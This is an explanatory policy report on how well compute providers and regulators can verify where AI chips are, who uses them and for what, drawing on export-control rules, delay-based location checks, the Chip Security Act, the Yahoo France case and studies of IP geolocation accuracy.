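# Can compute providers tell where AI workloads run, who runs them and what they are for?

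## What would a compute provider have to find out, and what can it see?

A compute provider is a company that makes computing power available to others. The best-known are the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but the term also covers smaller firms that rent out little except AI chips, and operators of data centres, the buildings that house thousands of servers. Training a leading AI model, which means building it by running enormous amounts of data through it, takes tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, connected to work as one machine. Inference, which means running the finished model to produce answers, also takes many chips. Because the chips are so expensive, few developers own enough of them, and most rent. Customers send their work over the internet, so they can be in a different country from the machines.

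Governments have difficulty controlling rented chips because export controls, the laws that limit which goods may go to which foreign buyers, work mainly at borders, and a rented chip need never cross one. Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips in the mid-2020s could apparently still rent time on them elsewhere. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links that demand to the sudden rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the world's top importers of AI chips. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, issued a rule against the practice, saying it aimed to stop customers from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). Some governments also worry about who is training very powerful models, which leads them to the same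 compute providers.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic treatment of the idea that compute providers could do part of a regulator's work. It describes them as "regulatory intermediaries", private companies that check other companies on a government's behalf. It compares them to airlines, which verify passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them, and to banks, which keep records and look into odd transactions. Compute providers could protect AI systems from theft, record how much computing each customer uses, verify some of what customers claim, and cut off those who break the rules. The idea is appealing partly because there are far fewer large providers than banks, and each serves several AI developers. Heim and colleagues wanted scrutiny only of the few customers, mostly big companies, that rent enough computing to build or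 run the most capable models.

### Ways of renting

How much a provider can learn depends heavily on what exactly it rents out.

In a managed model service, the provider runs a finished AI model and customers send it requests, usually through an automated connection between programs (an API). Customers have no direct access to the machine. Heim and colleagues excluded these services from their definition of a compute provider because they were concerned with customers who choose what to run, but they thought the same roles might be useful there.

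Virtual machines give the customer more control. Software called a hypervisor divides a physical server into several simulated computers, and the customer installs its own programs on one or more of them. This is the usual form of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which customers rent raw computing power.

Bare-metal rental removes the hypervisor, so the customer runs a whole physical server directly. Lambda, an American chip-rental company, reports that its largest customers have chosen bare metal. Some want predictable performance, and others have sensitive data and want as few layers as possible between it and the hardware. This is a problem for the idea of using providers as intermediaries, because regulators care most about the biggest customers, and providers run the least of their own software on bare-metal servers.

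With colocation the customer owns the machines as well. The provider is closer to a landlord, supplying floor space, electricity, cooling and network lines.

Any of these can also involve resale. A reseller rents capacity in bulk and rents it out again in pieces, which puts at least one more company between whoever runs the chips and whoever uses them. The chips themselves may have passed through a separate set of middlemen. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes chips moving from Nvidia through server builders and a few large distributors to many small resellers around the world.

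### Three facts, and five meanings of "jurisdiction"

Regulators want to know where the chips are, who the customer is, and what the computing does and is for. Avellar and Grunewald sort their ten proposed checks for chip exports in the same way, into location, end user and end use. They rate three of the six location checks highly effective, and none of the four checks on users and uses above "medium". These ratings are the two authors' judgements and no field trial supports them, but it makes sense that location checks would work better. A chip is a physical object in a building, while a customer's identity comes mostly from documents and a purpose may exist only in somebody's plans.

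The third fact also has two parts, what the machines are doing and what the work is for. A provider may be able to infer from outside signs that a cluster is training a model. It may not be able to tell whether the model will sort medical scans or pick military targets, since the training could look much the same.

Suppose a Singapore company uses a reseller to rent 800 Nvidia H200 chips in a Malaysian data centre. The company's ultimate parent, the firm at the top of its chain of ownership, has its headquarters in China. The rental would be just over the threshold in the November 2026 rule, which is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the American measure of chip power. That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch.

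In which jurisdiction is this rental? There are at least five answers:

- The location of the chips: Malaysia. This settles whose inspectors can walk in, and which export licence the chips needed on the way there.
- The location of the person logging in. The company's engineers might work from Singapore, from Shenzhen or from a hotel, and this can change between morning and afternoon.
- The customer's place of incorporation: Singapore, as the company register will confirm.
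- The headquarters of the ultimate parent: China.
- The home of whoever finally benefits. That could be the parent. It could equally be some other firm for which the Singapore company is training a model, and nothing in the example settles it.

Lawmakers already use several of these meanings, sometimes in one sentence. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires applicants for certain chip export licences to list remote users who are located in China or seven other countries, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. The November rule depends on where the parent has its headquarters. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), it also covers customers that train or provide models for companies in restricted countries, so the final beneficiary matters too. A provider could therefore know for certain that its chips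 are in Malaysia and its customer is in Singapore, and still lack the information it needs to comply.

The provider may also face contradictory demands from its home country and the country where its data centre is located. Heim and colleagues cite the CLOUD Act, which the United States passed in 2018 after facing limits on its access to data that American providers stored abroad.

### What is in the provider's records

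Heim and colleagues used interviews and the privacy policies of six companies, large and small, to work out what data providers collect. These sources are good evidence of what providers normally collect, but weaker evidence of how reliable the records would be if someone tried to deceive the providers. Their categories can be grouped into three layers.

A provider's account and billing records include names, addresses, payment details, sometimes identity documents, and the internet addresses people log in from. They also include the type and number of chips and the hours of use. Heim and colleagues note that customers can fake much of the identity information but would find it very hard to alter the chip counts and hours, because the provider itself allocates the machines.

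From the type and number of chips and how long a customer has them, a provider can work out the most computation the customer could have done, without looking at the customer's software. An H200 can do at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training. Eight hundred of them running at full speed for 30 days could do about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or about twice that in an 8-bit format. Both figures are below the 10<sup>25</sup> at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities. The provider cannot tell whether the customer has a second cluster elsewhere. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) identifies this as the main limit of such records, since they cover only one provider's business.

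The second layer is telemetry and network records. Telemetry means automatic readings such as power draw, temperature and memory use, while network records show how much data moves between servers and in or out of the building. Providers already collect much of this to keep the machines working properly. Telemetry can help distinguish training from other work without exposing the customer's secrets, an advantage that *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) stresses. But a power reading that contains none of the customer's data also reveals little about the customer's purpose.

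The last layer is the customer's code and data, including the model itself. Answering most questions about purpose would require examining this layer, which providers ordinarily do not do. Heim and colleagues found that providers typically cannot retain or inspect this material, by design, and that their terms allow access only with permission, under legal compulsion, or when the health of the system requires it. Confidential computing restricts access further by keeping data unreadable to the machine's owner even during processing, though it may one day let customers prove selected facts about their work.

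| Kind of rental | Account and billing | Telemetry and network | Code and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed model service | Open, but accounts may be small and numerous | Open | Requests and answers pass through the provider's own software |
| Virtual machine | Open | Mostly open, through the hypervisor | Normally closed, by design and contract |
| Bare metal | Open | Partly open: hardware health, power, network traffic | Closed |
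| Colocation | The tenant's lease and power bill | The building's power meter, perhaps the network line | Closed |
| Resale | The reseller's account only | As for the kind of rental underneath | As for the kind of rental underneath |

The virtual-machine row doesn't show that some providers have restricted their own access. A company that controls the hypervisor is in a strong technical position to look inside its customers' virtual machines. But *Host and Instance Features*, a document from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes limiting staff to a small set of approved functions on the host machines, with no way to open an interactive session on them. Customers pay for that restriction, and a law requiring providers to look inside would require them to undo it.

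Providers can still monitor servers that they rent out as bare metal. Lambda gives customers direct access to processors, memory and disks, but it keeps a separate management controller that monitors hardware health and controls start-up, and a network processor that the customer's system cannot reach. Together with power readings and the traffic between servers, these let the provider see a good part of the middle layer. A colocation landlord can see much less, and might not know how many chips are in a tenant's locked room.

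A provider of managed services runs the model itself, so it can check requests automatically. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes a system that would keep and inspect logs only after a precise filter had flagged likely misuse. When customers rent hardware and run their own models, checking content might require advances in confidential computing, according to the same paper. But identifying customers is harder with managed services. Customer checks for training involve a few large, identifiable clients running long jobs, while *Beyond Training* (2026) observes that checks for inference must handle large numbers of small requests, many of them generated by software.

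In the Malaysian case, the data centre operator's account records list the reseller, and the reseller's list the Singapore company. The operator may have excellent readings from all 800 chips while the reseller has none. China may not appear in either company's files until someone asks who owns the Singapore company and gets a true answer.

### When the provider is the one under suspicion

The discussion so far assumes an honest provider that wants to know the truth about its customers. Customers can fool such a provider, but it controls the tools that measure their workloads. A customer who wants to disguise a training run has to change the run itself. Heim and colleagues expect this to make the run less efficient, which is a deterrent when a run costs tens of millions of dollars.

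A regulator who doubts the provider has less reason to trust the same power log, because the provider could have edited it, or metered one hall and left out another. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), nothing guarantees the telemetry if neither the host computer nor the chip is trustworthy. Meters outside the chip are harder to tamper with, but Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone put only a weak limit on what a dishonest operator could hide.

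Besides smuggling, there is a risk that AI developers and compute providers will collude on false reports. Many developers run their own data centres or have close financial ties to the company that does, and Heim and colleagues warn that this gives both sides unusually strong reasons to collude. They argue that developers should not escape scrutiny by calling their computing "internal", and they suggest outside inspection, whistleblower protection and perhaps licences for providers. In the United States, a 2023 executive order set out to make providers identify foreign customers and report their largest training runs, but the government revoked it in January 2025, before any of these safeguards were in place. Ansari concludes that the accuracy of such reports has not been tested against anyone trying to cheat.

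Physical inspection also has weaknesses. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that dummy servers with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers stood in for machines already on their way to China, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the operator may be lying, so an inspector must both check that the declared uses of the chips are true and rule out undeclared uses. An honest provider hardly faces the second task, since it knows which buildings it owns. Baker and colleagues think that security features in the chips and separate monitoring devices could eventually do both, but they expect that a determined state could get round them until much more research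 is done. The methods closest to ready are old ones, such as interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers, and nobody knows how well they would work with staff who are loyal or afraid.

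## Can anyone verify where the chips are?

A cloud provider can look up where a job is running because its software assigns the job to particular machines and its inventory lists each machine's building and rack. Google tracks the location of chips across its data centres, as Reuters reported in May 2025.

Customers get a less precise location, called a region, which is a named group of data centres in one area, such as Singapore or Ireland. The big cloud companies let customers choose a region when they rent a machine, and generally promise to keep stored data there unless the customer arranges otherwise. A rented server stays in its region, and a training run usually does too, because the chips need very fast links to one another. But customers copy backups to a second region in case the first one fails, and some set their services to switch over automatically. Inference is the easiest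 to move. Amazon and Microsoft both sell versions of their managed model services that send each request to whichever region has spare capacity, sometimes in another country.

These records are useful only to people who trust the operator. A chip seller loses track of its chips after delivery, a regulator sees what the operator files, and a reseller's customer may have only a place name on a web page.

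The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that bought heavily from Nvidia, shows why trust may not be enough. In June 2025 an American official and the Singaporean police questioned its chair over whether technology declared as bound for Malaysia had gone to China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, which carried a New York Times investigation. Nvidia says it blocked sales to the company that summer, but shipping records show more than $800 million of equipment containing Nvidia chips reaching Megaspeed over the next eight months. In autumn 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended the relationship and said Nvidia had "counted every one" of its chips there (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*).

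Bloomberg then found a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, a type that Washington has never cleared for export to China, in a Shanghai data centre served by a contractor of Megaspeed's. Thomas (2026) explains how in *Jensen Huang Said Nvidia's Blackwell Racks Were Too Big to Smuggle*. The contractor had pledged the rack as security for a $14 million loan, and a serial number in the loan papers matched an entry in a public warranty database. Neither the seller's count nor the government's records had revealed the rack. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Bloomberg could not establish how the rack got there.

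### Timing a reply

The obvious solution is to have each chip report its position by satellite, as a phone does. This works badly for AI chips. Satellite signals often cannot get through data centre walls, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, points out that a cheat can fake them with about $200 of equipment. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that the most promising method is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message. Delay-based location verification, as this is called, works as follows:

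1. The verifier chooses a server at a known place, called a landmark, near where the chip is supposed to be.
2. The landmark sends the chip a random number that nobody could have predicted, and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its manufacturer built into it, and sends back the result.
4. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. A valid signature means that this particular chip replied.
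5. The landmark converts the time into a distance. The message cannot have travelled faster than light, so the chip cannot be farther away than light could go, there and back, in that time.

The owner can't record a reply in advance because the number is random. The key is secret, so a machine in Malaysia can't answer on its own for a chip in Shenzhen. It would have to forward the challenge to Shenzhen and wait for the signature, which would measurably delay the reply.

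The chip's maximum distance is the signal's speed multiplied by half the round-trip time. Light in ordinary glass fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond (ms), so if a reply takes 1 ms, the chip is within about 100 km. Light in a vacuum covers about 300 km per ms, which gives 150 km. The larger figure is safer because microwave links and newer hollow fibres carry signals at close to the vacuum speed.

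A chip that answers a landmark in Singapore in 5 ms is within 500 km of it if the signal went through ordinary fibre, and within 750 km whatever the signal went through. The nearest part of mainland China is roughly 2,200 km from Singapore, so the chip isn't there. But it could be in Singapore, Malaysia or parts of Indonesia. The Malaysian city of Johor Bahru is just across a narrow strait from Singapore, and Kuala Lumpur is about 300 km away.

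| Reply time to a Singapore landmark | Farthest the chip can be, in ordinary fibre | Farthest it can be, at vacuum speed | Does this rule out mainland China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km | Yes |
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km | Yes |
| 18 ms | 1,800 km | 2,700 km | Only if the owner has no link faster than ordinary fibre |
| 25 ms | 2,500 km | 3,750 km | No |

A chip's owner can delay its reply but cannot shorten the signal's travel time, so the chip can look farther away than it is but not nearer. This suits export enforcement well, because a smuggler with chips in China wants them to look as if they were in Malaysia, which the method makes difficult.

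It also means that a slow reply doesn't show where the chip is. A chip in Johor Bahru might take 40 ms to reply because of a congested line or an indirect route, and the verifier could only conclude that the check had failed. Using more landmarks narrows down the location, since the chip must lie inside every landmark's circle.

Chips near the Chinese border are harder to verify. Hanoi is about 140 km from the border, so a landmark there could rule out China only if the chip replied within roughly 0.9 ms, assuming the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. Signing the reply also takes time, and each extra millisecond adds 150 km to how far away the chip could be. To avoid this delay, the chip could sign once to open a secure session, and the landmark could then time much quicker exchanges within it.

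The idea of using reply times to put an upper limit on a device's distance is older than AI chips. The cryptographers Stefan Brands and David Chaum published protocols for this in 1993. In 2011 Zachary Peterson, Mark Gondree and Robert Beverly proposed combining network delays with proofs that a server holds a particular file, so that cloud customers could check which country their data was in. Files are harder to locate than chips in one respect, because a provider can keep one copy at home to pass the test and another abroad. A chip can't be in two places, though a copy of its key could let another device pass the test for it.

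### Ways to beat it

IAPS, a think tank, expects delay-based checks to locate a chip to within 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the method of calculation and other conditions. This is much less precise than satellite positioning, which is accurate to between 3 and 100 metres. IAPS treats finding a chip anywhere in the world as a separate problem with several unresolved difficulties. Showing that a chip is not in a forbidden country is easier, and IAPS thinks chipmakers should probably add this second capability as soon as possible.

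One of its warnings concerns dark fibre, spare cable that a company can lease for its own use. Messages on a private line avoid the congestion and detours of the public internet, so they arrive sooner than a verifier might expect. This matters if the verifier bases its limit on normal internet speeds. For example, it might accept any reply under 30 ms because internet traffic from southern China to Singapore normally takes longer. A direct private line could in principle carry the reply in about 22 ms, so a smuggled chip would pass. Dark fibre makes no difference if the limit is based on the speed of light, but the verifier then needs more landmarks and will wrongly fail more chips with poor connections.

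Copying the secret key out of a chip would defeat the method, since a cheap computer in Malaysia could then answer in the chip's place. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports location checks, concedes that software-based versions are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware would be, but argues that a smuggler supplying a large data centre would have to fool the check for many thousands of chips.

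The simplest way to evade a location check is not to answer it. Smugglers typically divert chips in transit, before anyone has plugged them in, so a diverted chip may never reply. Avellar and Grunewald note that timing checks give little visibility during shipping and warehousing. The verifier would notice a missing chip only if it had a register of every chip sold and where each should be, which is why IAPS recommends one. Even then, some chips would be silent for innocent reasons, because they are broken, switched off, still in their boxes, or in data centres deliberately cut off from the internet. If a register listed 100,000 chips and 2% were silent for such reasons, investigators would have 2,000 false leads to separate from the smuggled chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using timing as a first filter and sending inspectors, or asking for a live video tour, when something looks wrong.

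Some proposals don't use landmarks. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, one engineer describes systems that regularly confirm one another's presence, so a thief would have to move the whole group together to avoid detection. This shows when a machine has been separated from the group, but not where any of the machines are.

### What has been built

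IAPS estimated that a software-only scheme would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a higher IAPS estimate for worldwide coverage of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, based on 100 to 500 new landmarks at about $25,000 each per year. Both sums are very small compared with the price of the chips. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also found in September 2026 that timing checks were the cheapest option.

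There is less evidence on accuracy. Transformer describes a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips, using rented Google servers as landmarks, but gives no error figure. The demonstration is good evidence that the basic technique can work. It doesn't show how many chips with honestly reported locations would fail the check in a year, or how well the check would work against an owner with money and engineers.

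Nvidia has the most relevant product. Reuters reported in December 2025, in an article carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, that the company had built optional software that could indicate which country a chip was in. It works by measuring the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. An Nvidia official said only that its accuracy was on a par with other internet-based services, which is not very informative. Many of those services estimate location from a connection's IP address, which a relay can disguise.

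The product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. Nvidia (2026) presents it mainly as a way for owners of large fleets to monitor temperatures, faults and idle machines. The customer installs a small program on its servers, and the program sends readings to a service that Nvidia runs. The program's code is public so that customers can check what it collects. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), signed proof of a chip's identity is available for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not for the older Hopper generation. The H200 is a Hopper chip, so for the 800 H200s in the Malaysian example, Nvidia's software would not supply the signature that makes timing hard to fake, although the H100 demonstration suggests that the hardware can produce one.

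While installation was voluntary, Nvidia's monitoring software could do little against smuggling. Operators could decline to install it, as Jacobs noted in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. In November 2026 Nvidia reportedly began requiring Southeast Asian cloud companies to enrol if they wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips. On 30 November it said it would also require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use the tool, so that they could show American auditors which chips they had and where. It also promised to check sites after delivery. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. By comparison, the Megaspeed sales figure that Nvidia gave the US government was about 50,000 chips too low,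 according to a Bloomberg report cited in Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). Nvidia has not announced a start date or any penalties for refusing.

Nvidia has told different audiences different things about whether its chips can be located. In 2025 it told congressional staff that this would take entirely new technology and that cheats could easily fool it, former staffers told Semafor. In November 2026 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former chip designer, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the opposite, in effect "yes, of course we can". Foster added that they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). The two positions are partly compatible, because estimating which country a cooperative customer's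 chips are in is much easier than locating chips whose owner is trying to hide them. But the claim that the technology did not exist looks weak, given that Nvidia announced a version of it in December 2025.

### The Chip Security Act

Foster is a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, the main attempt to make such checks compulsory. When a bipartisan group introduced it in May 2025, it would have required chipmakers to add location-verification technology to their chips before exporting them (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). Later versions are looser. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved one by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea (2026) reported that this version required neither location tracking nor remote shut-off, and let companies count some existing security practices towards compliance.

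The bill's lead sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered a similar text for the annual defence bill in June. The version that Huizenga set out in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data centre chips sent abroad. Any of these could qualify:

- regular on-site audits or stock counts;
- regular confirmations that all the chips are accounted for, from an American-headquartered company that keeps continuous control of them, or from another body that Commerce considers reliable;
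- timing checks against a trusted landmark;
- anything else that, in Commerce's judgement, can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chips.

Commerce could choose different methods for different regions and companies. The text would not require it to demand a kill switch, or a location check that needed physical changes to the chip. Commerce could also waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and other conditions were met.

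By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported on 4 December that the last of the necessary congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the defence bill with minimal changes. She described the requirement as "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism". Congress had not yet released the final text, and both chambers still had to pass it, but Eastland's wording and the June version both leave the method open. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* says the bill would require chipmakers to track their chips' location. This seems to overstate it, because Commerce could choose stock counts, which would not require chips to respond to a landmark.

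Supporters see the flexibility as a strength. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, points out that audits can cover data centres with no internet connection, and that companies would prove where their chips were without the government tracking them. It also accuses the trade associations of setting an impossible test by demanding proof that the technology works at global scale before anyone deploys it at that scale. Others think the bill has become too weak. Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, makes a sound objection to the word "periodic" in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, which is that an operator who knows when the auditors are coming can move things before they arrive. The alleged use of dummy servers in the Super Micro case suggests that even a visit can fail to show that chips are missing.

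Chipmakers object partly on technical grounds. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Its members also worry about losing foreign customers. ITI, a technology trade group, argues that monitoring would add to allies' existing doubts about American technology, which it considers unfounded (reported in DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*). Critics compare location checks to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government proposal for encryption hardware with a built-in way for officials to listen in (AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* discusses the parallel). China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors.

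The comparison with the Clipper Chip is technically weak, because a timing check reads no customer data and cannot switch anything off. The commercial worry is harder to dismiss, because foreign buyers may not care about the difference. ITI has a stronger argument against an earlier version of the bill, which raised the possibility of "workload verification methods". These would check what customers run, which is far more intrusive than checking where a chip is.

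A chip's signed reply does not show who is using the chip. All 800 H200s in the Malaysian data centre could pass a perfect location check every hour while engineers in Shenzhen used them remotely to train a model. Huizenga's June text would have Commerce study this gap, first by assessing ways to detect whether anyone has illegally "diverted or accessed" a chip, and in later assessments by examining how to prevent unauthorised use or access. But the requirement Commerce would have to impose within a year covers only diversion.

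## Can a provider tell where its users are?

Engineers who use rented chips in another country have to connect to them, and every connection carries an IP address, the number that tells the network where to send the replies. A provider therefore always has some evidence about where its users are. Companies have been guessing locations from these addresses since the 1990s, and in 2000 a French court examined how accurate the guesses were.

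### The Yahoo case

In the spring of 2000, sellers on Yahoo's American auction site were offering about 1,000 Nazi objects, which French law forbids displaying for sale. Two French organisations, the anti-racism league LICRA and the Jewish students' union UEJF, sued in Paris, and on 22 May a judge ordered Yahoo to make it impossible to reach the auctions from France. Yahoo's lawyers replied that the company had no technical means of telling which visitors were French, The New York Times reported.

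Gomez asked three experts whether this was true. Vinton Cerf had co-designed the internet's basic protocols, Ben Laurie was a British security programmer, and François Wallon was a French technical consultant. On 20 November, Gomez issued the County Court of Paris' *Interim Court Order* (2000), which quotes their findings at length.

The experts estimated that Yahoo could recognise about 70% of French users from their IP addresses. They relied on figures from AFA, the association of French internet access providers, which told them that 20.57% of connections came through providers whose addresses did not look French and that its members served 87% of people who went online from home. The experts didn't show their calculation, but multiplying the remaining 79.43% of connections by 87% gives 69%. This cautiously counts everyone who used a non-member as unrecognisable. But nobody had measured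 Yahoo's own visitors, or those among them looking for Nazi objects.

The rest were hard to place for reasons that still apply. AOL's French customers appeared to be in Virginia, where the network that AOL used had its headquarters. Employees of large companies appeared to be wherever the company's private network joined the internet. Some people deliberately hid their addresses with "anonymizer" sites.

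Laurie and Wallon proposed asking visitors with ambiguous addresses to declare their nationality on their honour. They thought the two methods together would identify close to 90% of French users. That would require about two in three of the unrecognised users to tell the truth. The experts offered no evidence of this, and people who badly wanted to see the auctions had the most reason to lie.

Cerf did not support this part. He said that users could lie, that Yahoo would have to question visitors all over the world because of one French order, and that many people considered such questions an invasion of privacy. Many also deleted cookies, the small files that would have saved them from answering again at each visit. All three experts warned that even the 70% might not last, because access providers were becoming more international and users more protective of their privacy. They also said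 that they were answering technical questions, not endorsing or criticising the court's decisions.

Gomez found the estimate good enough. Yahoo was already showing French-language advertisements to visitors from France, so he reasoned that it could either recognise those visitors or was misleading its advertisers. He added that Yahoo could check where buyers wanted their purchases delivered. This point was weaker because buyers and sellers arranged payment and shipping between themselves, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Yahoo!, Inc. v. La Ligue Contre Le Racisme et L'Antisemitisme* (2001). He gave Yahoo three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs (about $13,300) for each day of delay.

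Instead of appealing in France, Yahoo sued the two organisations in California in December 2000. Early in 2001 it banned most Nazi items from its auctions for everyone, a decision it said was unrelated to the French orders. The California judge, Jeremy Fogel, ruled in November 2001 that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred enforcement of the French orders in the United States. In *Yahoo! Inc. v. La Ligue Contre Le Racisme et L'Antisemitisme* (2006), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit overturned his ruling and had the case dismissed, by six judges to five. Three of the six thought the American courts had no power over the French organisations, and the other three thought it was too early to decide the dispute. The French court had never imposed a penalty, and LICRA and UEJF said they did not intend to seek one if Yahoo kept up its current level of compliance.

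In the American case the two sides also disagreed about how much the original order demanded. The English translation required Yahoo to take "all necessary measures", but lawyers for LICRA and UEJF said the French was closer to "all reasonable (or available) measures". Gomez's second order fits their reading better, because he insisted on compliance even though he knew the best available filter would miss about one in ten French users.

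### How databases locate an address

To locate a user, a provider looks up the user's IP address in a database sold by a company such as MaxMind, DB-IP, IP2Location or IPinfo, because the address itself does not contain a location. *RIPE Atlas Measurements and Geolocation Providers* (Marques and Gasser, 2026) describes how these companies collect clues from the registries that hand out addresses, routing data, lists that network operators publish about themselves, and reply times. The companies then divide the addresses into blocks and give each block a single location, which the provider gets when it looks up any address in that block.

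For ordinary connections, location databases now almost always give the right country. Nabi, Bliton and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Prefix*, checked four databases against 37,302 observations in 175 countries, mostly from schools and from volunteers who host measurement devices. Each database gave the wrong country for fewer than 1% of the observations.

The databases were much less accurate at locating users within countries. On fixed lines the median error was between 3 and 16 km, depending on the database, but on mobile networks it was between 179 and 207 km. In Asia, more than half of the estimates were off by more than 100 km. Nabi and colleagues attribute much of the error to the size of the blocks. About 70% of mobile blocks cover places more than 100 km apart, and the databases give everybody in a block the same location. City-level estimates are therefore unreliable in the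 region where the Malaysian data centre and its Singapore customer are, though a rule about countries doesn't require them.

The low error rate for countries was measured after Nabi and colleagues removed addresses that appeared at more than one site, because these probably belonged to relays or to networks where many users share an address. That was sensible for their purpose, but it excluded many of the cases that would worry a regulator. Also, nobody at the schools was trying to disguise the school's location.

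Addresses in data centres are harder to locate. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Leung and Gasser (2026) collected public test servers run by network and hosting companies, and removed those whose stated locations conflicted with their reply times. For the remaining servers with older-style IPv4 addresses, databases from three vendors gave the right country only 56–65% of the time. IPinfo's database was right 96% of the time, but only 69% for the newer IPv6 addresses. Both authors work for IPinfo, so the ranking deserves some caution. Their finding that the task is difficult is more credible, because IPinfo's own database also did poorly on IPv6. This difficulty matters to compute providers because much of their traffic comes from customers' programs running in other data centres.

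Marques and Gasser, who also work for IPinfo, tested a broader mix of addresses by checking whether each location estimate was physically possible given the reply times. On 30 June 2026, the estimated country was physically possible for 94–99% of IPv4 addresses and 81–89% of IPv6 addresses. These figures are closer to upper limits on accuracy than to accuracy rates, because a slow reply is compatible with a large area, which can easily include a wrong country.

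Satellite internet can also make users appear to be in the wrong place even when they aren't hiding their location. Starlink passes its customers' traffic to the public internet at only about 65 known points, so a customer may appear to be thousands of kilometres from home. *StarLoc* (2026) reports average errors of 275 to 2,203 km across eight regions when a database uses those points as customers' locations. Nabi and colleagues found two databases that placed 167 satellite connections from Fiji in the United States.

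### When the address belongs to somebody else

Even a perfect database would locate only the address, and the address may belong to a machine far from the user.

Company networks are the most common innocent reason that a user appears to be somewhere else. An engineer in Shenzhen who works for a Singapore firm may have to connect to the firm's network first, for security, and the network then sends all traffic through a gateway in Singapore. The cloud provider sees the gateway's address, which is correctly located in Singapore. The engineer has hidden nothing and may not know what address the provider sees.

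Many unrelated people can also share one address. Hsu, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, searched for such addresses in the logs of a company that delivers web pages for other sites. They looked for traffic that rises and falls smoothly with the time of day, as it does when hundreds of people use an address, because traffic from one household is irregular. Only 1–3% of active IPv4 addresses were shared on this scale, but they sent between 25% and 54% of IPv4 traffic, depending on the country. Most belonged to internet access companies, which have run short of IPv4 addresses. These addresses usually still indicate the right country, but they don't identify a person. About 14% of the traffic from shared addresses came from cloud companies' own networks, largely from relay services.

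A relay service forwards a customer's traffic through its own server, so websites see the server's address instead of the customer's. Virtual private networks (VPNs) sold to the public work this way, and customers usually choose a country from a menu. *How to Catch when Proxies Lie* (Weinberg, Cho and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the servers were in the countries on the menu. It covered 2,269 servers from seven services, which together advertised 222 countries and territories. The researchers connected through each server to computers at known locations, timed the replies, subtracted the time needed to reach the server, and worked out where the server could be, much as verifiers do with chips.

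Weinberg and colleagues say that at least a third of the servers were not in the advertised country, but their final count is 638 servers (28%), of which 401 were on a different continent. The advertised country was uncertain for another 642 servers and credible for 989. Weinberg's explanation, quoted by Carnegie Mellon University, was that many servers in one place cost less than one server in each of many places.

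The databases mostly matched the relay companies' claims. For one of the seven services, the timing tests could support at most 42% of the advertised locations, yet three of five databases matched 99% of them. Weinberg and colleagues suspected that relay companies were influencing the databases, though they had no hard evidence. Doing so would not be difficult, since the databases draw partly on what network operators report about themselves.

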